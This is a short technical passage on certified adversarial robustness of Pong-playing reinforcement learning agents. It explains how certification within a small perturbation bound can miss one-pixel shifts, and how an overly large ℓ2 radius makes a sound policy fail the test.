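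Robustness within the ε limit may give little protection against other changes to the image. In Pong, Zhang and colleagues certified a perfect score of 21 for an SA-DQN agent at ε = 1/255, but in Sun and colleagues' experiments, an agent of the same type lost every point when the image moved by one pixel.

A larger radius does not always make the test better. Once the ℓ2 radius around the invented Pong frame reaches 1.70, the allowed perturbations include frames with the ball in a different place. A policy that acts the same way on all of these frames cannot respond to the ball's position, so a good player that judges each frame separately has to fail the test.
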